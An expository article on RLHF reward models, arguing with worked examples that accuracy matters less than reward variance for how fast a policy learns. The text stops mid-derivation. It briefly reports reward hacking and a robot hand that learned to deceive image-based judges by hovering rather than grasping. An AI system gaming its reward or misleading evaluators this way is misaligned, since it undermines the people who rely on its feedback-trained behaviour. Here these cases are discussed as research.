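# Are more accurate reward models always better teachers for reinforcement learning from human feedback?

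## How a reward model trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals such as helpfulness, which hardly anyone could define with a formula but most people can recognise when they compare two replies. People can't read every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on a set of human judgements and use its scores instead. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

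The language model learns from the reward model's scores and never from people directly, so the quality of those scores matters a great deal. Benchmarks mostly grade reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as people do. Whether a more accurate reward model produces a better language model, or produces it sooner, depends on how the training procedure uses the scores.

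### From ranked answers to a score

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT at OpenAI, and much later work follows their recipe. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts. In reinforcement learning, a language model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The fine-tuned model is the initial policy, the one reinforcement learning starts from.

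The contractors also ranked answers. For each prompt a labeller put between four and nine sampled answers in order, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues then took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. For a pair in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training loss is

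$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons. It subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score, converts the gap into a probability that people would prefer the higher-rated answer, and penalises the reward model more the further that probability falls below one. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, a gap of 1 to about 73% and a gap of 2 to about 88%. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

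Their reward models ordered about 72% of pairs the same way as the labellers who supplied the training data, and about 70% the same way as labellers who had not. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so part of a reward model's apparent error is disagreement among people.

### What one training step does

With the reward model fixed, developers adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

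$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The notation follows Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* studies how accuracy relates to the speed of learning. The first term is the average score that the policy $\pi_\theta$ earns from the reward model, also called the proxy reward because it stands in for what people want. The second is the KL penalty, which is weighted by $\lambda$ and grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of the initial policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For an individual answer, this means losing some reward if the answer has become much more likely than it was under the initial policy. The penalty is common but optional. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws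 for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set it to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those that tested the penalty itself.

Policy gradient is the usual way to climb this objective. Take a single prompt and leave the penalty aside. The policy samples, say, four answers, and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5. An answer's advantage is its score minus the policy's current average for that prompt, so with the sample mean as the estimate the four advantages are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The update raises the probability of the first answer, lowers that of the last two, and takes nothing from the second. Then the policy samples again, from its new distribution. As a formula, the gradient is the average over sampled answers of

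$$\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x),$$

where $b$ is the baseline, the figure against which the step compares each score. Because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, subtracting the same $b$ everywhere leaves the average gradient as it was. It only makes the estimate less noisy.

Suppose a policy has three possible answers, A, B and C, which it gives with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The reward model scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the average score is 0.36. Suppose the policy also has one adjustable number per answer (a tabular policy, a simplification that many proofs rely on). The gradient for each number is then the answer's probability times its advantage (its score minus the average), which is −0.096 for A, +0.042 for B and +0.054 for C. One step of size one moves the probabilities to about 57%, 32% and 11%, and the average score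 to 0.374. C has almost four times B's advantage but gains fewer percentage points because the policy seldom produces it, so a high score on an answer the policy almost never gives has very little effect at first.

The algorithms in common use differ mainly in the baseline:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an extra network, the value function or critic, to predict the reward still to come from each partial answer, and uses that prediction.
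- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each answer with the average score of the other answers sampled for the same prompt, so the 0.9 above would face a baseline of about 0.37.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the +0.4 above into roughly +1.6.

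PPO was the default for some years, but it requires holding up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the initial policy, the critic and the reward model. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on few continuations, so the noise that PPO is designed to suppress is not much of a problem. In their experiments, plain policy gradient beat PPO by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO also beat PPO. A recent survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), also reports that RLOO reduces noise without keeping a critic in memory. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to a policy gradient with access to a true value function, which suggests that its group baseline saves computation with little loss.

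All three methods turn differences between scores into changes in probability, and for the question of accuracy this matters more than which method is used. GRPO's division by the standard deviation alters the size of those changes, so it needs separate treatment.

### A ground truth that nobody observes

Judging whether a reward model is right requires a standard to compare it with. Razin and colleagues state the usual assumption that preference data reflect an unknown ground truth reward, a function that gives every answer the score it deserves. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the same assumption as a person having desires consistent with some reward function, then list ways it fails.

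Some of these problems are mundane. Labellers get tired, and they disagree, so no single function can match them all. A deeper problem is that a reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it, because this looked like grasping from the viewer's angle. The labels themselves were wrong, so a reward model that reproduced them perfectly would have been wrong too.

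The assumption survives because "more accurate" and "improved" both need a fixed standard. But measuring progress against human opinion throughout a training run takes a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a strong reward model as a stand-in for the ground truth. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold reward model, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They could then train a policy on a proxy and measure the policy's gold score as often as they liked. Razin and colleagues do the same with a public reward model called ArmoRM. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

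A gold reward model makes the question of accuracy testable because an experimenter can compute a proxy's accuracy exactly on any set of answers, and can even construct a proxy that never misorders a pair. The design leaves out the gap between what labellers mark and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to transfer. If the gold model and the proxy both score long answers too highly, for example, the proxy will seem more accurate and its mistakes less harmful than a human judge would find them.

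Gao and colleagues also left out the noise found in human labels. They always marked the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one, whereas human labellers contradict each other on about a quarter of pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* includes runs with noise added to the labels, but artificial noise differs from real disagreement between people. Results from gold reward models seem most trustworthy on the mechanics of training, where it hardly matters whose preferences the gold model encodes, and least trustworthy on how much a given reward model would please real users.

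### The argument for accuracy

Why would anyone expect accuracy to settle which reward model trains best? The reasoning is rarely spelled out, but it comes to something like this:

1. Accuracy measures how far a reward model agrees with the ground truth reward.
2. Policy gradient raises the proxy reward.
3. The more closely the proxy agrees with the ground truth, the more a rise in the proxy raises the ground truth.

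So training with a more accurate reward model should yield more ground truth reward. Razin and colleagues dispute this conclusion, but they call accuracy a "natural yardstick" for much the same reasons.

The premises may not hold, since agreement on a benchmark's answer pairs may not carry over to the policy's own answers, and the proxy reward can keep rising while the ground truth reward falls, which is known as reward hacking. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow for a training run of limited length, because they don't determine how fast the proxy reward rises.

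The ground-truth reward gained after a hundred steps is roughly the rise in proxy reward multiplied by the ground-truth gain per unit of proxy reward. Accuracy affects the gain per unit. The rise in proxy reward depends on the advantages, and therefore on how widely the reward model spreads its scores over the answers the policy tends to give (its reward variance). Suppose one reward model's proxy reward rises by 1.0 with a ground-truth gain of 0.5 per unit, and another's rises by 0.2 with a gain of 1.0 per unit. The policy trained on the first gains 0.5 in ground-truth reward, and the policy trained on the second gains 0.2. This arithmetic is crude, since the gain per unit can change during training, but it shows that a more accurate reward model is not necessarily a better teacher.

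If a more accurate reward model is merely slow, training for longer sometimes lets it catch up. But computing time costs money, and Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly stop after a few passes over the prompts because long training on an imperfect reward model can lower the ground truth reward again. How much the option of longer training matters depends on what "better teacher" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways. It can mean the reward model that produces the largest gain in ground truth reward within a fixed training budget, the one that brings the policy to the highest ground truth reward at any time, or the one that leaves the policy with the highest ground truth reward if training continues. A different reward model can be best under each meaning, as these invented figures for the ground truth reward show (all runs start at zero).

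| Reward model | After one pass over the prompts | Highest point of the run | End of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

A is the best teacher on a tight training budget, C is best for a developer who can tell when to stop, and B is best for one who cannot. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward did peak and then decline as training on the proxy continued. Stopping at the peak is easy with a gold reward model but much harder without one, because the proxy reward may still be rising when the ground truth reward starts to fall. Razin and colleagues base their theory on the budget sense of a good teacher, which they measure by the time a policy needs to gain a set amount of ground truth reward.

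## What accuracy measures and what it ignores

The loose definition of accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, doesn't specify which pairs to test or how to count ties. Razin and colleagues settle both. They fix a prompt $x$ and a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of answers, and define the accuracy of a reward model $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r_{\mathrm{RM}}) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y')\big)\Big],$$

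where $r_{\mathrm{G}}$ is the ground truth reward and the sign of a number is 1, 0 or −1. For each pair, this means subtracting one answer's score from the other's, doing the same with the ground truth, and checking whether the two differences have the same sign. Accuracy over a set of prompts is the average over the prompts.

A tie in the reward model's scores counts as correct only if the ground truth is also tied. A reward model that gives every answer the same score therefore has an accuracy of zero, not 50%, on pairs where one answer really is better. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, count only half a mistake when just one of the two rewards has a tie. The choice hardly matters for a reward model whose scores run to many decimal places, because it almost never produces ties.

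### Five answers and two reward models

Suppose a prompt has only five possible answers, with these invented figures:

| Answer | Initial probability | Ground truth reward | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.9 |
| D | 0.299 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| E | 0.001 | −1 | −1 | −0.7 |

Five answers make ten pairs. Reward model 1 orders all ten correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Reward model 2 correctly orders only the four pairs that contain A, so its accuracy is 40%. Razin and colleagues use the same pattern in one of their proofs. With $n$ answers, a reward model that correctly orders only the pairs containing the best answer has an accuracy of at most $2/n$, which is close to zero for a language model because the number of possible answers is enormous.

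Reward model 1 ranks the answers correctly, but the gaps between its scores are very different from those in the ground truth. A is better than B by 0.8, but reward model 1 scores it only 0.01 higher. Between the best answer and the fourth best, the ground truth falls by 1.2 and the score by 0.03. These mismatches don't lower its accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each difference. Replacing every score $r$ with $\psi(r)$, where $\psi$ is any strictly increasing function, preserves the signs and therefore the accuracy. For example, one could multiply the scores by a thousand, cube them, or compress the top four into a narrow range, as reward model 1 does. Sriraman and Block prove this invariance for their own measure of misordered pairs. They also show that the same kind of change can make the squared error, the average squared gap between score and ground truth, arbitrarily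 large.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart two answers are in the ground truth. Reward model 2 reverses B and C, which are 0.2 apart, and B and E, which are 1.2 apart, and each reversal counts as one wrong pair in ten. A reward model can therefore be nearly right about every answer and still have mediocre accuracy. Sriraman and Block construct such a case by placing many answers within a narrow band of quality and shifting each score up or down at random by twice the width of the band. As the band and the shifts shrink together, the squared error goes to zero, but the share of misordered pairs does not.

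### Is there a true distance to get right?

One could defend accuracy by arguing that the order of answers is all there is to measure. People compare answers and almost never put numbers on them, so Sriraman and Block doubt that a numerical ground truth means anything beyond the order it implies. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) similarly argues, on practical grounds, that a reward model meant for ranking a language model's outputs only needs to put them in the same order as the true reward. The Bradley-Terry loss also tries to get the probability of each preference right, which the paper argues is a harder problem than necessary.

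Comparisons can carry some information about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose people prefer one answer to a second 95% of the time, and the second to a third only 55% of the time. The first gap in quality is presumably bigger. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this precise for a standard model of human error, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Under that model, noisy comparisons reveal the size of the gaps, but they would reveal only the order if people made no errors. This depends on people's errors following the model, and those of tired or careless labellers may not.

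But the dispute matters less for training than it seems. Policy gradient methods use the differences between scores, so the sizes of those differences affect what the policy learns whether or not they correspond to anything real. A developer who considers them meaningless still has to train with some set of differences.

### The same reward model, several accuracies

Accuracy can depend heavily on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ in the definition. Reward model 2 has an accuracy of 40% when all ten pairs count equally. Its accuracy drops to about 25% if each pair consists of two different answers sampled from the initial policy, because the policy seldom gives A and most pairs involve only B, C and D. It would be 100% if every pair compared A with another answer.

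*On-policy accuracy* is a reward model's accuracy on answers sampled from the policy being trained, and *off-policy accuracy* is its accuracy on answers from any other source. Razin and colleagues point out that during RLHF the reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, so accuracy measured on other prompts and other models' answers may be misleading.

Their own reward models show how far the two can diverge. They trained five on different mixtures of data and tested each on answers from the initial policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and on answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In both tests, they treated a strong reward model's ranking of the answers as correct.

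| Share of prompts with training pairs from the initial policy | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model with the highest on-policy accuracy has the lowest off-policy accuracy, and vice versa. So which reward model is more accurate may depend on whether accuracy is measured on-policy or off-policy.

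On-policy accuracy also changes as the policy changes. Suppose training led the policy to give answer A 80% of the time, with the rest split evenly between B, C and D. Most pairs of different answers would then contain A, and the on-policy accuracy of reward model 2 would rise from about 25% to about 92% without any change to the reward model. Accuracy can also fall if the policy shifts towards answers that the reward model misjudges. A figure computed before training describes the start of the run, and updating it requires new labels on answers from the current policy.

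On-policy testing therefore takes a lot of resources, and it may help less than the argument suggests. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that sampling the test answers from the model they were optimising did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor of the outcome.

### How benchmarks measure accuracy

Most published accuracy figures come from fixed benchmarks, which are off-policy for nearly everyone who uses them. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the most widely used of these. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and accuracy is the share of items in which the chosen answer scores higher, so random scoring gets 50%.

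Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs of replies with a verifiable reason for the preference. Some items pair working code with a buggy version, and others pair a refusal with a harmful reply. The easier chat items pair a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's. There are about 3,000 prompts, each with one such pair, in four sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). Older preference test sets form a fifth section, which counts for half as much as each of the others in the overall score. One reason they give for the lower weight is noise. On some older sets, disagreement among the labellers caps any reward model's accuracy at 60% to 70%.

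ArmoRM, the public reward model that Razin and colleagues use as their ground truth, led the RewardBench table in that paper with an overall score of 89.0. It scored 96.9% on chat, 76.8% on hard chat, 92.2% on safety, 97.3% on reasoning and 74.3% on the older sets. The hard chat items include trick questions and pairs of answers with similar ratings, so the 20-point drop from ordinary chat partly reflects how close together the answers are. An overall score therefore depends a good deal on how many hard pairs the benchmark includes.

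*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) followed a year later. For most prompts, it puts one correct answer beside three wrong ones, which lowers the score of random guessing to 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real users. The answers come from 20 models or from human writers. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, but a harder benchmark isn't necessarily more relevant. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much poorer guide to training results than accuracy on the training prompts.

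Reward model 2 would pass tests like these every time, in either format, if A were the correct answer and the wrong answers were drawn from B, C, D and E. It makes mistakes only when ranking those four against each other, and a test with one clearly good answer doesn't measure that ranking. Yet the initial policy gives one of those four answers 90% of the time. Benchmarks built around a verified good answer are a sensible way to check whether a reward model recognises quality, but they may not show much about how it ranks the middling answers that a policy mostly produces at first.

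RewardBench 2 does measure the distance between scores in one domain, Ties. Its 102 prompts each have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Malik and colleagues want a policy to receive a stronger push towards correct answers than towards one favourite among them. Since the test compares one gap with another, dividing all the scores by a hundred would not change the result, so the test can't detect when all the gaps are tiny.

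### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling is a common use of reward models for which order is enough. The policy produces $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score, without any training. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal here, meaning no other reward model gives a higher expected ground truth reward with the same policy and the same $N$.

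The proof is short. Take any batch of sampled answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$. The reward model has no influence on which answers are in the batch, only on which one the system returns. A perfectly accurate reward model orders the batch exactly as the ground truth does, so its top-scoring answer has the highest ground truth reward in the batch (if several share the top score, they are equally good). Another reward model $r'$ also has to return something from the batch, and nothing in the batch is better than the best. Writing $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$ for the answers that the two reward models select,

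$$r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,\hat{y})=\max_{i}\,r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y_i)\;\ge\; r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,\hat{y}').$$

This holds for every batch, so it holds on average.

The five answers provide a check. With $N=2$, the chance of returning each answer is as follows.

| Answer | No selection | Best of 2, reward model 1 | Best of 2, reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| B | 30% | 45% | 9% |
| C | 30% | 27% | 27% |
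| D | 29.9% | 9.0% | 44.8% |
| E | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Expected ground truth reward | 0.099 | 0.262 | 0.117 |

Both reward models pick A whenever it is in the pair of samples, which happens 19% of the time. In the other 81% of cases, reward model 1 picks the better answer and reward model 2 picks the worse one, because it ranks B to E in reverse order. The small gaps between reward model 1's scores don't affect which answer it picks, since 0.03 beats 0.02 just as 1 beats 0.2.

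The guarantee holds only for *perfect* accuracy, and near-perfect accuracy can fail badly when $N$ is large. A reward model that ranks E first and gets every other pair right has an on-policy accuracy of about 99.7% under the initial policy, because E is so rare. With $N=2$, its expected ground truth reward is 0.260, almost as high as reward model 1's. With $N=1000$, E appears in the batch about 63% of the time and the system returns it whenever it appears, so the expected ground truth reward falls to about −0.26, which is worse than no selection. At that batch size, reward model 2, with its 40% accuracy over the ten pairs, would return A almost every time.

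Sriraman and Block derive a general bound with the same behaviour. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the returned answer beats a fresh sample from the original policy, and compare best-of-N with any policy one might hope to match. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the reward model misorders pairs sampled from the original policy. The shortfall in win rate is then at most a constant times

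$$N\,\varepsilon\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

plus a second term, which shrinks as $N$ grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. When $\varepsilon$ is zero the first term disappears and more samples can only help. Otherwise there is a trade-off, and the right $N$ depends on how accurate the reward model is. For the reward model that puts E first, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.002, so $N\varepsilon$ is 0.004 with two samples and 2 with a thousand. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so by then the bound guarantees nothing. Sriraman and Block also show that a small $\varepsilon$ cannot by itself guarantee a high expected reward, since a rare misjudged answer can be arbitrarily bad relative to the rest.

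The case for accuracy is therefore sound for best-of-N with a modest number of samples, and Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N better than those of PPO. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, and a single cut-off score for a whole dataset works only if scores mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it compares only answers to the same prompt. Policy gradient also needs the right order, but the size of each step depends on the gaps between scores, and reward model 1 scores A and B only 0.01 apart.

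## Reward variance and the speed of learning

Reward model 1 in the five-answer example ranks every answer correctly but barely separates the ones the policy usually gives. Reward variance measures this separation. Razin and colleagues define it for one prompt $x$, one policy and one reward model as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-V_{\mathrm{RM}}\big)^2\Big],$$

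where $V_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the policy's average score for the prompt. It is the average squared distance between an answer's score and that average. An equivalent form uses pairs of answers, $y$ and $y'$, sampled independently from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Expanding the square gives two squared terms, which each average to $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$, and a cross term, which averages to $-2V_{\mathrm{RM}}^2$ because the samples are independent. The total is $2\mathbb{E}[r^2]-2V_{\mathrm{RM}}^2$, which is twice the variance.

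Accuracy also compares scores within pairs, but it uses only the sign of each difference, whereas reward variance uses only the size. Multiplying all of reward model 1's scores by −1 would reduce its accuracy from 100% to zero without changing its reward variance. Reward variance can be estimated by sampling answers from the policy and scoring them with the reward model, whereas measuring accuracy requires ground-truth labels.

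The pairwise form shows where a reward model's variance comes from. For reward model 2, pairs containing answer A account for about 98% of the variance, and those are the pairs the model orders correctly. For reward model 1, pairs containing E account for about 91%, although the policy gives E only once in a thousand answers. Reward model 1's scores for the other four answers all lie within 0.03 of each other.

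Razin and colleagues warn against confusing reward variance with the variance of gradient estimates, a more familiar quantity in reinforcement learning. A training step estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, so the estimate varies with the sample. Subtracting a baseline from every score reduces this variation but doesn't change the reward variance, which would be the same even if one could compute the gradient exactly.

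Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the reward variance by $c^2$, so the variances of two reward models are comparable only if their scores are on a common scale. Whether larger scores would speed up training is a separate question. In the example, all scores lie between −1 and 1, the range that Razin and colleagues assume in their proofs.

### From score gaps to speed

For a tabular policy, the link between reward variance and speed can be derived in a few lines. Each answer $y$ has one adjustable number, its logit $\theta_y$, and its probability $\pi(y)$ is $e^{\theta_y}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all answers. Raising the logit of $y$ by a tiny amount $\delta$ increases the probability of $y$ by $\delta\,\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and reduces that of every other answer $z$ by $\delta\,\pi(y)\pi(z)$. The average score therefore changes by $\delta\,\pi(y)\,(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)-V_{\mathrm{RM}})$.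 The term in parentheses is the answer's advantage $A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)$, so the gradient is probability times advantage, as in the earlier three-answer example.

Gradient flow, the limit of very small steps with exact gradients, moves each logit at exactly that rate:

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y).$$

The average proxy reward then rises at the sum, over all answers, of each logit's effect multiplied by its speed. Without a KL penalty, both factors are $\pi(y)A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)$, so

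$$\frac{dV_{\mathrm{RM}}}{dt}=\sum_y \pi(y)^2A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)^2\;\le\;\sum_y \pi(y)A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)^2=\mathrm{Var}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}\big].$$

The inequality holds because a probability is at most one, so squaring it can't make it larger. The reward variance therefore sets an upper limit on how fast the proxy reward can rise.

The ground truth reward rises at a slightly different rate. The reward model still sets the speed of each logit, but the effect on the average now depends on the ground truth advantage $A_{\mathrm{G}}(y)$:

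$$\frac{dV_{\mathrm{G}}}{dt}=\sum_y \pi(y)^2A_{\mathrm{G}}(y)\,A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y).$$

An answer contributes positively when the reward model and the ground truth agree on whether it is better or worse than the policy's average. The size of its contribution grows with the square of its probability and with the size of its advantage, or distance from that average, under each of the two rewards. The ranking of the answers matters only through these advantages.

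### The five answers again

The table below applies the last formula to the two reward models at the start of training.

| Answer | Probability squared | Ground truth advantage | Advantage, model 1 | Contribution, model 1 | Advantage, model 2 | Contribution, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.019 | 0.000171 | 1.710 | 0.01540 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.000082 | −0.290 | −0.00263 |
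| C | 0.09 | −0.099 | −0.001 | 0.000009 | −0.190 | 0.00170 |
| D | 0.0894 | −0.299 | −0.011 | 0.000294 | −0.090 | 0.00241 |
| E | 0.000001 | −1.099 | −1.011 | 0.000001 | 0.010 | about 0 |
| Sum | | | | 0.00056 | | 0.0169 |

Reward model 2 misorders six pairs out of ten, but only its error on B noticeably hurts training. It ranks C and D in the wrong order but correctly places both below the average, so training lowers the probability of both. Reward model 1 gives every advantage the correct sign, but its advantages are tiny for the answers that matter. Its one large advantage, for E, has almost no effect because of the squared probability of one in a million.

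Training directly on the ground truth gives a third case for comparison.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over the ten pairs | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.0011 | 0.331 | 0.115 |
| Initial rise in the reward used for training | 0.000023 | 0.0408 | 0.0179 |
| Initial rise in ground truth reward | 0.00056 | 0.0169 | 0.0179 |

At the start, ground truth reward rises about 30 times faster with the inaccurate reward model than with the perfectly accurate one. The speed depends on how long the proxy's gradient is and how well its direction matches the ground truth's gradient. Reward model 1 has the better direction, with a cosine of 0.87 between its gradient and the ground truth's, against 0.62 for reward model 2 (1 would be a perfect match). But reward model 2's gradient is about 42 times as long, which easily makes up for its worse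 direction.

More variance isn't always better, though. Reward model 2 has nearly three times the variance of the ground truth, and its proxy reward rises more than twice as fast. But training on it raises the ground truth reward slightly more slowly than training on the ground truth does, because some of the changes that increase the proxy reward don't increase the ground truth reward.

### When the gradient vanishes

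Language models aren't tabular. They build an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each parameter affects a great many answers. Does low reward variance still slow them down? Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that it leaves them with almost no gradient. For any prompt,

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta V_{\mathrm{RM}}\big\|\;\le\;6\,L\,J\;\mathrm{Var}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}\big]^{1/3}.$$

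Here $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $J$ (the norm of a matrix called the Jacobian) is the most that a small change in the parameters can move the logits of the next token. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so a policy whose answers are all equally bad has as little gradient as one whose answers are all equally good.

The proof sorts the answers into two groups, those whose reward is within a distance $c$ of the average and those further away. The near group contributes at most $2LJc$ to the gradient, because its rewards hardly differ. Answers in the far group may have large advantages, but by Chebyshev's inequality their total probability is at most the variance divided by $c^2$, so they contribute at most $4LJ$ times that ratio. Setting $c$ to the cube root of the variance balances the two contributions and gives the bound. The 2023 paper also shows that PPO's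 gradient vanishes in the same way at the start of each iteration.

To test this in practice, Razin and colleagues trained two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, with PPO on seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, many prompts had almost no reward variance at the start even though their average reward was low. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage. The pretrained model often just continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its outputs earned the same poor score. Across NarrativeQA's training prompts, the initial standard deviation of the reward (the square root of its variance) correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed the prompt's average reward. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, the correlation was only 0.05.

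These correlations could instead reflect too little exploration, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from one. To separate this from the effect of a small gradient, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained a network to spread its probability over several labels per input, then rewarded a single label, which for some inputs was not among the original ones. On those inputs, the network started with nearly all its probability on equally wrong labels. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning reached one quickly. This is fairly strong evidence that a small gradient is enough to cause slow learning.

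On NarrativeQA, a short period of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54, while higher learning rates did not help. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled prompts for 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuned policy produces a wider range of good and bad answers, so the same reward function gives more varied rewards.

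Each of these experiments compared different prompts under one reward function, rather than different reward models on the same prompts, and none of the reward functions came from human feedback. But the bound doesn't depend on why the variance is low, so it also applies to a reward model that gives good and bad answers nearly the same score.

### A minimum training time

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. For example, a quantity that starts at 0.001 and grows at a rate equal to its current size reaches 1 after about 7 units of time. Starting from one millionth would only extend this to about 14. If a policy's gradient could grow like that, low initial variance would cause only a minor delay.

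In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues rule this out by limiting how fast the reward variance itself can grow. Two things determine its growth. One is how fast the parameters move, which is at most a constant times the cube root of the variance. The other is how much the variance changes when the parameters move. Since the variance is an average of squared advantages, shifting probability between answers changes it at most in proportion to its current value. Multiplying the two gives

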